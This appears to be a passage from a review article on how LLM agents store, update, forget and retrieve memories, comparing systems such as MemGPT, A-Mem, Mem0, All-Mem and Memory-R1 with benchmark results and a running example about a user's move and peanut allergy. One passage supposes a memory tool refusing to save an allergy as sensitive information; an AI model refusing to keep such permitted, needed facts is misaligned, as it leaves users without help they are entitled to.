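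The rule can favour an outdated fact. Suppose that the assistant has used Maya's Leeds address nine times, most recently five days before she asks about a dentist. She mentioned Lisbon only two days ago, and the assistant hasn't yet used it:

Leeds: e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.61

Lisbon: e^(−2/1) ≈ 0.14

The old address is more than four times as strong as the new one. Fading also removes important facts that rarely come up, such as an allergy that a user mentions once. Zhong and colleagues call their model exploratory and highly simplified, and they meant it to make an AI companion seem more natural. Mem0 now uses a milder version that ranks recently used memories higher and idle ones lower, and says this never deletes or hides anything.

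#### Rewriting a summary

MemoryBank also has a model summarise each day's conversations, then combine the daily summaries into an overall one. It builds a description of the user's personality in the same way. The program includes the overall summary and the description in the prompt, along with any memories it retrieves. MemGPT keeps a similar running summary, but the program updates it when the context window fills rather than every day.

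A good summary could record Maya's move in one sentence: "Maya moved from Leeds to Lisbon in September." That preserves the current city, the old one and the date, and the model doesn't have to search for them. But the model has to choose what to keep before anyone asks a question. It could easily keep "lives in Leeds" from an earlier summary and drop a remark about boxes. A summary also doesn't link statements to their sources, so the assistant can't check whether Maya said something or the model inferred it. MemoryBank, like MemGPT, also keeps the original messages, so the assistant can recover from such mistakes.

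### Merging notes without losing the originals

Lv, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *All-Mem*, combine a tidy store with a complete record. Each memory has its original text, a generated summary and keywords, a time, and a flag that makes it visible or hidden. Searches start only from visible memories. A model periodically reviews recent memories and their neighbours, and can propose three kinds of edit:

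- **Split** divides a memory that mixes several topics.
- **Merge** replaces several repetitive memories with one.
- **Update** refreshes the description of a current memory and hides the one it has superseded.

The program accepts one of these edits only if the model rates its own confidence in the proposal at 0.9 or higher, the best threshold Lv and colleagues tried. It then hides the old memories and links the new ones to them. To answer a question, the program finds the nearest visible memories, follows a limited number of links to hidden ones, and gives the model the original text of the best matches.

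For Maya, the search would start from the Lisbon memory and could still reach the Leeds one if she asked where she used to live. The old address could also end up in the prompt when she asks for a dentist, because the final ranking depends on similarity to the question, not on which memory is current.

On LoCoMo's invented conversations, All-Mem had an F1 score of 52.2 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 43.1 for Mem0, 34.6 for A-Mem and 25.3 for MemGPT. Hiding some memories improved All-Mem's score more than keeping links to them did. The score fell to 47.6 when Lv and colleagues made every memory visible, and to 50.1 when they removed the links to hidden memories.

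These gains probably came from reducing clutter rather than handling changed facts. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no question in LoCoMo requires choosing between an old value and a new one. In All-Mem's run on LongMemEval, merges made up 70% of the edits and updates only 20%. Lv and colleagues don't report a separate result for the update operation in their main comparison.

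On LongMemEval, All-Mem used about 1,800 tokens per turn to maintain its memory, with 539 for writing the turn and 1,237 for background work. If the model wrongly marks a memory as superseded, searches no longer start from it, although its text remains stored.

### Saving space, correcting errors and deleting on request

A system may forget a stored fact to save space, to remove false information, or to comply with a user's request. The methods above serve some of these purposes better than others.

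The context window and search accuracy usually limit an agent's memory more than disk space does. Hiding a memory or ranking it lower eases both limits, and the system can undo either step if the memory turns out to be useful.

A fact that is no longer true may still be part of a correct answer. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who changes the date of a flight to Lisbon. An out-of-office reply should leave out the old date. But when another user asks how the timing of a diabetes drug has changed, the assistant needs every earlier schedule. Whether to use an old memory therefore depends on the question and can't be decided from the memory alone.

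A fact that a user asks to delete may be true, current and in frequent use, so neither fading nor a search for contradictions would remove it. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a user tells an assistant to forget details about a phone's battery, then asks which details about the phone it may still use. If the user wants the data erased, hiding the original message isn't enough, and other parts of the store may contain the same information. In MemGPT, it may also be in working context and the running summary. In A-Mem, the model may have used it to revise the descriptions of other notes, and MemInsight may have included it in the labels for a whole session.

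Lv and colleagues acknowledge that keeping all the original evidence raises privacy concerns, and that a commercial system would need explicit deletion. Filtering memories just before the model answers is a poor substitute for deletion. Wang and colleagues tested two filters that judged memories from their text alone, in 72 cases. When the filters could reject at most 1% of the evidence needed for answers, neither caught any forbidden memories. A system should therefore record a deletion request when the user makes it, and apply it to everything derived from the original message.

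### Testing whether systems keep up with changes

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to test whether memory systems answer from the current situation or an earlier one. In one conversation, a user decides that a quarterly bonus under $1,900 will stay in the current account and one over $6,200 will go into a retirement account. When a $7,017 bonus arrives, the user emphasizes putting it toward retirement. Later the user mentions in passing that the next bonus is $1,517, then asks whether it will go to retirement "like last time". The correct answer is that it should stay in the current account, because it is under $1,900.

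The test has 322 questions, 190 on short conversations (about 165 turns) and 132 on long ones (about 600 turns). A program worked out the right answer and the most likely wrong one before a language model wrote the dialogue. In 39 questions, the older value is still correct, so a system that never updates anything gets them right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its two right-hand columns split the DeepSeek results into those 39 questions and the other 283, using the published scores for each question type.

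| What the model worked from | Qwen-3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Older value still correct | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 14.9 | 14.9 | 64.1 | 8.1 |
| Embedding search of plain turns | 13.0 | 20.5 | 100.0 | 9.5 |
| A-Mem | 12.7 | 19.9 | 94.9 | 9.5 |
| Mem0 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 94.9 | 7.1 |
| StateMem, Fan and colleagues' own system | 23.3 | 36.3 | 87.2 | 29.3 |

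With DeepSeek, more than half of the correct answers from A-Mem and Mem0 came from the 39 questions where not updating gives the right answer. On the other questions, A-Mem did no better than a search of the unprocessed conversation, so revising old notes gave it no visible advantage. Mem0 gave the expected wrong answer to about 60% of all the questions. Longer conversations didn't lower the scores of A-Mem or Mem0. With DeepSeek, A-Mem got 15.8% right on short conversations and 25.8% on long ones, while Mem0 got 16.8% and 18.9%. StateMem fell from 41.1% to 29.5%.

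The low scores don't show that memory systems usually fail when a fact changes, because for most types of question Fan and colleagues kept only scenarios that a small model with the whole conversation got wrong at least three times out of five. They also tested fairly small models with reasoning turned off, so stronger models may do much better. The result isn't evidence for or against overwriting in particular, because they don't say which version of Mem0 they installed. They describe the older design, which has an update phase, but according to Mem0, since April 2026 that package has only added facts, not updated them.

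StateMem's results are more useful for comparing methods, because Fan and colleagues tested its parts separately. At each turn, a model extracts facts and identifies any older facts they supersede. The program keeps these older facts but hides them from the answering model. With DeepSeek, extraction alone scored 17.4%, and marking superseded facts raised this to 29.8%. With the weaker Qwen model, marking added less than two points. This supports marking facts as out of date, at least when the answering model is good enough to use the result. But StateMem targets the same kinds of mistake as the test, and Fan and colleagues regard its lead as an upper bound.

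Another test gave the answering model the whole conversation along with each system's memories. In a sample of 60 questions, prompting DeepSeek to trace each relevant value through the conversation in order raised its score with A-Mem from 33.3% to 75.0%. Prompting it for an ordinary summary of the relevant information raised the score to 51.7%. A summary written without knowledge of the question did worse than no summary and produced more outdated answers than any other version. This result counts against systems that rely on a running summary, though the test didn't include MemGPT or MemoryBank.

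#### Changes that nobody states

A move also changes facts that the user never mentions. Once Maya lives in Lisbon, she has a different nearest airport, and visiting her sister no longer takes her abroad. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests facts like these, which follow from several records but appear in none of them. In one example, an employee's hotel booking moves from a foreign city to one in their home country. The number of foreign business trips falls from three to two, although no record contains either number.

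One test covered Mem0 and three other memory systems, but not MemGPT, A-Mem or MemInsight. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning turned off, answered 1,503 questions using the text that each system retrieved. Mem0 scored highest of the four, at 48.3%. A plain keyword search of the original records scored 58.3%, and the model scored 79.8% when given the whole history.

Much of the gap between Mem0 and keyword search came from how much text each returned. Both returned 15 items, but Mem0's were extracted facts while keyword search's were whole sessions. When Gao and colleagues allowed both up to 16,000 tokens, the scores on 400 questions were 77.3% and 78.8%, a difference of six questions. But extraction often lost important information about rules, such as which expenses a company reimburses. When the researchers asked about rules directly, Mem0 supplied what the model needed only 17% of the time.

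Gao and colleagues also repeated 132 questions at five points as the histories grew. They counted how often a system that had been right before a change was right again afterwards:

| | New record states the new answer | New answer follows only indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Memory systems | 82.4% | 41.1% |
| Search of the original records | 83.3% | 63.1% |

The figures for stated changes are rough, because only 18 of the 106 changes were stated, but the drop for indirect changes is large enough to be convincing. Overwriting an old fact and giving it an end date both depend on noticing that a new statement contradicts it. "Lives in Lisbon" contradicts "lives in Leeds", but it doesn't directly contradict "flies from Leeds Bradford Airport".

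A system could record that the airport depends on the address, and check the airport again when the address changes. StateMem does this, but with DeepSeek it scored 36.3% with the feature and 37.3% without it, partly because it sometimes marked facts as doubtful when they were still correct. A system could instead store only what the user said and work out the consequences when a question arrives. It would then have to find all the relevant records and reason about them correctly. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the whole history in its context window, turning on moderate reasoning raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 93.3%.

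## Should the agent decide what to remember?

Letta argues that agents should control their own memory by calling tools. One of its examples is a research agent that saves its current plan to stay on track in a long project. But deciding what to remember involves at least five decisions, and a designer can give some to the model and leave the rest to the program.

### Who decides what in the three designs

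| Decision | MemGPT | A-Mem | MemInsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to write | The program saves every message; the model decides whether to save facts and notes | The program, at every message | The program, at every turn |
| What to write | The model, for facts and notes | The model adds a description, keywords and tags to the message | The model adds labels to the turn |
| How to organise it | The developer fixes the stores; the model chooses where a fact goes | The model links notes and revises nearby ones | The model makes up the attribute names |
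| When to search | The model | The program | The program |
| What to discard | The program removes old messages from the window; the model replaces text in working context | Only old descriptions and tags, which the model overwrites | Nothing |

Xu and colleagues criticise systems, including MemGPT, whose developers fix how memories are structured and when they are saved and retrieved. They are right about the structure, because MemGPT's developers chose its stores in advance, but A-Mem gives the model less control over timing than MemGPT does. Xu and colleagues consider it more fundamental for a store to reorganise itself than for an agent to choose when to search, but A-Mem's structure is also partly predefined, because every note has the same fields.

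### The argument and a hard case

The case for leaving these decisions to the agent rests on four premises:

1. No fixed rule can foresee which details will matter later.
2. A model can judge this better than a rule when it writes the memory.
3. The agent will later know that it should search for what it wrote.
4. The improvement is worth the extra model calls and the mistakes they introduce.

An agent could be good at writing and bad at searching, or the reverse, so each premise needs its own evidence.

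Suppose Maya tells her assistant in June, "The wedding was lovely, but I went hungry because I'm allergic to peanuts and they were in everything." The rest of the conversation is about the wedding. In August she writes, "Book my team a table at the new Indonesian place on Friday." Indonesian restaurants often serve peanut sauce, so the assistant should check with the restaurant or warn her. It can do this only if her remark was saved and is retrieved for a request that mentions neither peanuts nor her health.

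### Predicting what will matter

A developer could write a rule that catches Maya's remark, such as "save every message about food or health", but writing rules for everything else that might matter is much harder. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaMem* that importance depends on the user and the situation as well as the fact. A user may want a full record of work but not of weekend errands, or may want to remember a manager's final decisions and a partner's emotional reactions.

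Rules that favour frequently or recently used memories, like MemoryBank's fading, tend to give little weight to facts that rarely come up. In *Keep It InMind*, the test of indirect questions that included the macaron recipe, Li and colleagues tried MemoryOS, which keeps a user profile in every prompt and promotes memories when a "heat" score passes a threshold. The fact that should have changed the answer reached the answering model in only 7.2% of cases. The answer suited the fact in 14.4%, since a model can sometimes give suitable advice without having seen the fact. The simple profile, a text file of up to 200 lines that GPT-5 mini rewrote after each session, reached 68.8% in the same test. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the promotion rule alone.

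The difficulty of predicting what will matter is also an argument against having the model choose in advance. The system might as well keep everything and decide what is relevant once a question arrives. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this reasoning in its design for REFIND, which stores chat logs unchanged and indexes them by keyword, without any model calls. When someone asks a question, an agent searches for up to four rounds, taking notes as it goes. It can restrict a search to certain dates, sees the messages around each match, and skips sessions it has already inspected.

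REFIND averaged 58.2% correct across six tests with about 2,800 questions. The best system that organised its memory in advance scored 53.2%, and a single keyword search scored 48.8%. The five-point lead is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues took the competing scores from an earlier paper and all the systems used GPT-4o mini.

REFIND still leaves the agent important decisions about searching, but not about writing. When the researchers allowed only one search, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on a set of 50 questions and by 20.4 points on a set of 15 with longer histories. The larger drop amounts to just three questions, but both results suggest that an agent benefits from reading what it has found before deciding what to look for next.

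#### Keeping the records and the notes

A system can keep both raw records and selected notes. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SoMem, which keeps every exchange unchanged and has an agent write documents about the topics that come up. The agent decides how to group the information and when to split or rewrite a document. Each statement has a footnote with a date and a reference to the original messages. The program rejects any edit that breaks a reference, but it can't check whether the statement is true.

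Fu and colleagues then hid either the records or the topic documents from the answering model, GPT-6 Luna, and tested it on LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions:

| What the model could search | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original records and the agent's notes | 88.96% |
| Original records only | 86.04% |
| The agent's notes only | 80.32% |

With both notes and records, the agent answered about 45 more questions correctly than with records alone, and about 133 more than with notes alone. Adding the notes helped most on multi-hop questions, where accuracy rose from 77.0% to 83.3%, probably because the notes bring together facts from different sessions. These figures come from one run of each version, and the researchers removed access to material only after the agent had built the memory. An agent that knew it would have only its notes might have written fuller ones.

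The objection is therefore right that a developer who can keep only records or only notes should keep the records. But notes can still be useful, and a mistaken one does less harm when the model can check it against the records. If an agent had written "Maya dislikes weddings with poor catering", the model could still find her allergy in the original message.

### How well models choose what to write

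*Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) tests a model's judgement most harshly, using text-based cooking games in which a player explores a house, reads a recipe and prepares the meal. After every step, one copy of a small model rewrote a note of at most 128 tokens, and another copy chose the next action from the note and what the player could currently see. The program discarded everything else, so a fact survived only if every rewrite kept it.

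With the full history, the acting model won 97.8% of the games. It also won nearly all of them with a note of about 47 tokens that the researchers' program had compiled from the true facts. With notes that a language model had written from a prompt, it never won more than 17%. Those notes had plenty of room for the necessary facts, but the model writing them didn't keep those facts.

Shen and Li separate the harm done by limited space from the harm done by poor choices:

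L(z) − L(h) = [L(z*) − L(h)] + [L(z) − L(z*)]

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the acting model gives to the correct next action, so lower is better. h is the full history, z is the writer's note, and z* is the best of eight notes of the same size written with hindsight. The first bracket, the loss from limited space, was close to zero. The second, "write-time regret", is the loss from choosing what to write without knowing what would come next. When a fact had to be kept for about 48 steps, write-time regret averaged at least 1.1 for every type of prompt. A regret of 1.1 cuts the probability of the correct action to about a third (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33).

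Shen and Li improved the writer's choices by adding a simple instruction to always keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, along with the layout of the house. In notes of up to 256 tokens, this raised the share of games won from 20% to 40% when the facts were needed soon, and from 2% to 22% after the longest delay. The instruction also helped more than training the writer did. So in a narrow task, a developer may be better than the model at predicting what will matter. This model had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably have chosen better. The result is mainly a concern for systems that keep only a running summary and discard the original.

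#### Saving too much

In ordinary conversation, models tend to keep too much. Chen and colleagues wrote five stories, each spanning ten weeks, in which a user regularly talks to six people and wants to remember different things about each. The stories included both facts the user wanted to remember and distractors. Without guidance, Mem0's extraction model kept 87% to 89% of the wanted facts but left out only 10% to 11% of the distractors.

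AdaMem is meant to improve on this by writing a policy for each person and revising it after weekly feedback. It kept 92% to 94% of the wanted facts and left out 18% to 20% of the distractors. By the tenth week, the policies matched explicitly stated preferences at a rate of 95%, so the model had learned the rule but often failed to apply it. Average accuracy on questions about the stories rose from 80.0% to 84.35%. A store containing only the right facts scored 96.2%, which suggests that better selection of what to store could still raise accuracy considerably.

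Saving too much is usually safer than saving too little. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) also concludes that broad extraction preserves the context for later answers better than selective extraction, though some of the reported differences are small. A system that saves nearly everything would probably save Maya's allergy, along with details such as the menu and the name of the band.

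Models do notice passing remarks. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) had five models write notes after chats about everyday matters, such as organising a garage, in which the user briefly mentioned anxiety about numbers or forms. The remark appeared in 78% of one model's notes and at least 99% of each of the others'. But the models recorded this single remark as a lasting trait. An assistant that reads such a note might later leave out figures that the user needs for a decision. The study tested for this and, after accounting for the effect of having had any earlier chat, found a clear effect for only one of the five models. In Maya's case, the opposite mistake would be to record "prefers peanut-free food", which makes a medical need look like a matter of taste.

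The profile file in *Keep It InMind* is the best evidence that a model can preserve important facts about a user. After 38 further sessions, the system with this file could still answer 98.4% of direct questions about the planted facts. But the user had stated each of those facts plainly, whereas Maya mentions her allergy in the middle of a story about a wedding. The program also controlled when the model updated the file. The result supports letting a model choose what to write, but doesn't show that it should also choose when to write it.

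### Knowing that there is something to look for

Suppose the assistant has saved Maya's allergy outside its context window. A careful agent might routinely search for dietary needs before booking a restaurant. Other connections are harder to guess. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user who owns a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but the agent doesn't know that this user has a cat.

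To find the stored message about the cat, the agent has to think of cats and search for them, because a query like "anything about this user that makes lilies dangerous" doesn't resemble the message. It would also have to think of toddlers, birds and guests with allergies, and search for each. Across the six memory systems in the test, the relevant fact reached the answering model in at most 12.0% of cases.

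#### An index in the window

One remedy is to show the agent what the store contains. SoMem gives the agent a list of files, a short document of core facts and the most recent notes at the start of every question. Letta's file-based memory also keeps an index in the prompt. An agent would be much more likely to check for allergies before booking a table if they were recorded in a file called `health-and-diet.md` rather than `june-conversations.md`.

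The agent has to choose these names before it knows what it will need them for. Fu and colleagues didn't report a test without the file list. They did remove the core facts, and accuracy on LoCoMo didn't change. But they note that LoCoMo has no question type devoted to lasting preferences or standing instructions, so the experiment can't show whether keeping Maya's allergy in that document would help.

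*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) proposes another remedy, designed for coding agents, in which notes carry their own trigger conditions, such as a file, an event, a date or a topic. The agent writes the note and its conditions, and the program brings the note back when the conditions are met. Maya's assistant could attach "show this whenever the user asks about food" to the note about her allergy. It would then no longer have to remember to search in August, but in June it would have to anticipate the kinds of request for which the allergy matters. A trigger for food wouldn't help if she asked about massage oils, some of which contain peanut oil.

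#### Checking every memory

A program can also avoid the guesswork by comparing the request with every stored memory. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Jetriever* (2026), a language model adapted for quick decisions reads the request alongside each stored exchange and estimates how likely the exchange is to help. The program then passes the five highest-scoring exchanges to the answering model. On the 125 cases from *Keep It InMind*, the relevant exchange ranked first in 84.8%. The final answers took the relevant fact into account in 76.0% of cases, close to the 84.0% when the researchers put the fact in the prompt.

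Searching 241 exchanges cost an average of 0.83 cents per request. At that rate, searching 10,000 would cost about 35 cents, so the method is affordable for a modest store but expensive for years of conversation. The same lead author worked on the test, REFIND and Jetriever, and other groups may find different results on their own cases.

Jetriever automatically checks every memory for each request, whether or not the agent suspects that one is relevant. Hu and colleagues note that letting a model choose when to search instead can reduce computation and keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. But letting the model choose works better for a question that refers to the past, such as "Which restaurant did we like last year?", than for Maya's request for a table. A system can handle both by retrieving some memories automatically and letting the agent search for more.

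### Memory in ordinary files

The simplest way to give an agent control over its memory is to let it keep text files and use the same tools on them as on any other files. This approach needs no special format for notes, links or labels. Letta argues that models handle these tools well because developers train them extensively on coding tasks, which involve opening, searching and editing files.

Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) tests this idea on LoCoMo. The company put each conversation in a file, which an agent running on GPT-4o mini could search by meaning or by exact text. The agent answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, compared with the 68.5% Mem0 had reported for its best version. Letta attributes the result to the agent's ability to write its own queries and keep searching. For example, it could shorten "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" to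 "Calvin motivation setbacks".

The test is often relevant to arguments about agents that manage their own memory, but this agent managed very little. It wrote no notes, because the file already held the whole conversation, and Letta's program had divided the file into passages and computed their embeddings. Letta also required the agent to begin with a search, because GPT-4o mini was a fairly weak model, so the agent chose only its queries and when to stop. The result therefore supports keeping everything and letting an agent search it, much as REFIND's result does. The test didn't measure whether an agent can recognize what is worth remembering, such as an allergy mentioned in a story about a wedding.

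Letta also has a commercial interest, because it sells a platform for building agents and Mem0 sells a competing memory service. The two companies were already in dispute over Mem0's published score for MemGPT, which Letta says it couldn't work out how to reproduce. Letta compared its own result with a published figure and didn't run both systems under the same conditions.

#### Anthropic's memory tool

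Anthropic's memory tool gives the model much more control. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory directory. The model requests each operation, and the developer's application carries it out and stores the files. In principle, the model can make all five decisions in the table above.

When a developer turns on Anthropic's memory tool, the API adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The API also adds a warning that the context window may be reset at any moment, so the model should record its progress. The model doesn't have to realise by itself that it should look in the directory, but it still has to follow the instruction and choose which files to open. If Maya's assistant sees a file about her diet, it has a good reason to read it before booking.

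Other parts of the guidance could work against her. Anthropic says that Claude usually refuses to save sensitive information, and a model might treat an allergy as sensitive. Anthropic also advises developers to periodically delete files that haven't been opened for a long time, but an allergy file may go unopened for months and still be the most important one in the directory.

For long software projects, Anthropic recommends a more rigid arrangement. In the first session, the model creates a progress log and a list of features to build. In each later session, it starts by reading both and ends by updating the log. This is close to fixed-trigger memory, since the developer chooses what kinds of information to save and when, and the model fills in the details. It suits software projects because developers know in advance that the model will need to find out what is finished and what remains.

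Anthropic has published little evidence on how much the tool helps. Its announcement reports that, on an internal test of agents carrying out complex searches, the memory tool improved performance by 39% when combined with context editing, which clears old tool results from the prompt. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). The announcement doesn't separate the effect of writing memories from the effect of searching them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who reports 30% faster document checks, but this was not a controlled test. Anthropic sells the models and services that use these features, so it benefits if developers adopt them.

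#### Whether agents keep their files in order

*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) compares agent-organised folders with unedited records and with searches of short passages. Organising the files roughly halved the work of finding information in large stores but did not improve any agent's answers. As the stores grew, all but the strongest agent gradually became less able to keep their files organised. Changing the tools affected the arrangement of the files as much as changing the model did, so some of what looks like the agent's judgement comes from the developer's choice of tools.

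*Librarian Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test with 435 questions, which used the same files in different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens spent finding files |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own folders | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| All files in one folder | 57.7% | 5,497 |
| Files shuffled between folders | 51.7% | 3,612 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two arrangements is well within the margin of error. The agent's folders saved 1,862 tokens per question, about a third of the tokens used for navigation. Misplaced files may have reduced accuracy, but that difference is also uncertain.

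### What the extra work costs

Organising files saves tokens overall only if the agent searches them often enough. If an agent spent 500,000 tokens on sorting and rewriting, for example, and then saved 1,862 tokens per question, it would break even after about 270 questions. Simple choices about file names and folders can achieve part of the saving without using extra tokens. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents needed 3 to 6 rounds of searching when files had readable names and sat in one folder, compared with 7 to 16 when files had random identifiers and sat in nested folders. On average, 42% of the agents' folder listings repeated one that an earlier or parallel session had already made. These tests covered file searches in general rather than memory, but they suggest that a ready-made index could save an agent a lot of repeated work.

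Extra computation also seems to help more in search than in writing memories. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) found that average accuracy on LoCoMo varied by 20 points across search methods, but by only 3 to 8 points across ways of writing memories. Storing plain passages, which takes no model calls, did at least as well as having a model extract facts or write summaries.

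Written notes can also introduce errors. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, SoMem scored 77.6% with GPT-6 Luna, while the same model scored 92.3% when it read the full history. SoMem still scored higher overall, at 76.5% against 65.8%. Its score on updated facts rose to 91.0% when DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the notes and answered the questions. How much an agent's notes help therefore depends on the model and on what people ask.

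Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether Maya's allergy is worth saving. A benchmark would count it as one question among hundreds, but missing it could put her in hospital. At $10 per million tokens, keeping a 20-token line about it in 10,000 prompts costs $2, before any discount for caching. A developer can tell in advance that allergies, medicines and standing instructions should be saved. A fixed rule can require the model to look for them in every conversation and keep them in every prompt, while the agent uses its own judgement for the rest.

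## Training agents to manage their memory

When no fixed rule applies, how an agent manages its memory depends on the model's judgement, and describing good judgement in a prompt does not give it to the model. Developers usually train models on the outcome of a single exchange or task, so a model seldom gets feedback on whether a note it wrote was useful months later.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Researchers call the resulting way of choosing actions a policy.

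Memory makes this harder because a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, making it difficult to tell which action deserves the credit (the credit assignment problem). Suppose an assistant performs 300 memory operations over a summer and then earns a reward of 1 for booking Maya a table at a restaurant that can cook without peanuts. Saving her remark about the wedding made the booking possible, but the reward doesn't distinguish that operation from the other 299. If the booking goes wrong, the cause could be a note the assistant never wrote, a note it deleted, or a search it didn't make.

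### Rewarding a memory by the answers it allows

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two agents, one to manage the store and one to answer questions from it. The memory manager uses Mem0's original four operations: add, update, delete and do nothing. For each new fact, it reads the related memories, chooses an operation and writes any new text. The answering agent receives 60 memories that resemble the question, 30 for each speaker, picks out the useful ones and gives a short answer.

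Nobody labels the manager's choices as right or wrong. The program applies an operation and passes the store to the answering agent, whose weights stay fixed during this stage. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, the more successful of the two training methods in the paper, the program samples G operations for the same situation and compares their rewards:

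Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σ ρᵢAᵢ − β D(π_θ ‖ π_ref)]

The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better or worse operation i did than the others in its group. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase J. The ratio ρᵢ compares the operation's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones, so raising J makes operations with a positive advantage more likely. D measures how far the policy has drifted from the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The other method, PPO, estimates the advantage with a second network and limits how much each update can change the policy.

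#### One deletion, two questions

In one LoCoMo conversation, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later mentions another called Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction, deleted the memories of Buddy and added one of Scout. The trained manager updated the old entry to include both dogs. The table shows this case with invented rewards for four sampled operations and two possible training questions.

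| Operation | What the store then holds | Reward: "How many dogs has Andrew adopted?" | Advantage | Reward: "What is his new dog called?" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the entry | Buddy and Scout | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Add a second entry | Buddy and Scout | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Do nothing | Buddy | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Delete Buddy, add Scout | Scout | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |

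Training on the first question makes the deletion less likely because it leads to the wrong answer, "1", while training on the second makes it more likely because it leads to a correct answer. What the manager learns to keep therefore depends on the questions in its training data.

Yan and colleagues made the credit problem easier by pairing each conversation turn with questions linked to that turn and with a memory store that GPT-4o mini had built from earlier turns. The reward then follows soon after the decision. But training may not penalize a deletion that removes information needed only to answer a question about a different turn.

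Small errors can also go unpenalized. In another of the paper's examples, the trained manager rightly kept the fact that Joanna finds turtles peaceful, which an untrained manager had deleted. But its rewritten entry about her allergies listed cockroaches among the reptiles. An exact-match reward discourages such a mistake only if a training question touches on it.

#### What training added

Yan and colleagues trained on 152 LoCoMo questions, validated on 81 and tested on 1,307, excluding adversarial questions. Judging by the uneven numbers, they probably divided the data by conversation, with one for training, one for validation and eight for testing. The table compares their results using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. "Imitation" is the same design trained to copy GPT-5's decisions, without reinforcement learning.

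| System | Llama, F1 | Llama, judge | Qwen, F1 | Qwen, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 29.2 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Imitation | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.1 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

Memory-R1 clearly beat Mem0, but training by imitation accounts for most of the difference. Reinforcement learning with GRPO beat imitation by four points with Llama and by 0.4 points (about five questions) with Qwen, as scored by the LLM judge. PPO, the other reinforcement learning method, did worse than imitation with both models. These results are stronger evidence for training on examples of this task than for reinforcement learning in particular.

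Some of the gain in F1 came from shorter answers. When Yan and colleagues trained the answering agent with the judge's score as the reward instead of exact match, its judge score rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but its F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7. When asked whether John and James had studied together, the agent trained on the judge's score gave a full sentence of explanation, while the one trained on exact match answered "Yes".

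A further comparison across three sizes of Qwen shows that F1 can be misleading. GRPO raised the 7B model's F1 from 29.4 to 41.3, but its judge score fell from 58.4 to 57.5. (The trained 7B model scored 61.5 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The 3B and 14B models improved on both measures, with judge scores rising by 17 and 13 points. Training probably improved how those two models used memory, but the 7B model's F1 gain could come entirely from a change in how it phrased its answers.

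### Training one agent to do the whole job

Memory-R1 splits the work between two agents. Two other methods train a single agent to manage its memory while it carries out a task.

#### MEM1 and the compact state

The agent in *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has no external store. At each step, it writes an internal state that combines what it has learned with its reasoning about what to do next, then either searches for information or answers. Once it has written the next state, the program removes the older material, which keeps the prompt short but loses any fact missing from the new state. The reward depends only on correct answers, so the agent has to keep useful facts to earn it.

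The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with PPO on tasks that combined two questions, each of which could need several Wikipedia searches. They then tested it on tasks with up to 16 questions. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task.

| System | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, keeping the whole history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with MEM1's prompt, untrained | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
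| The same, with A-Mem as a store | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.73 |
| MEM1 | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 |

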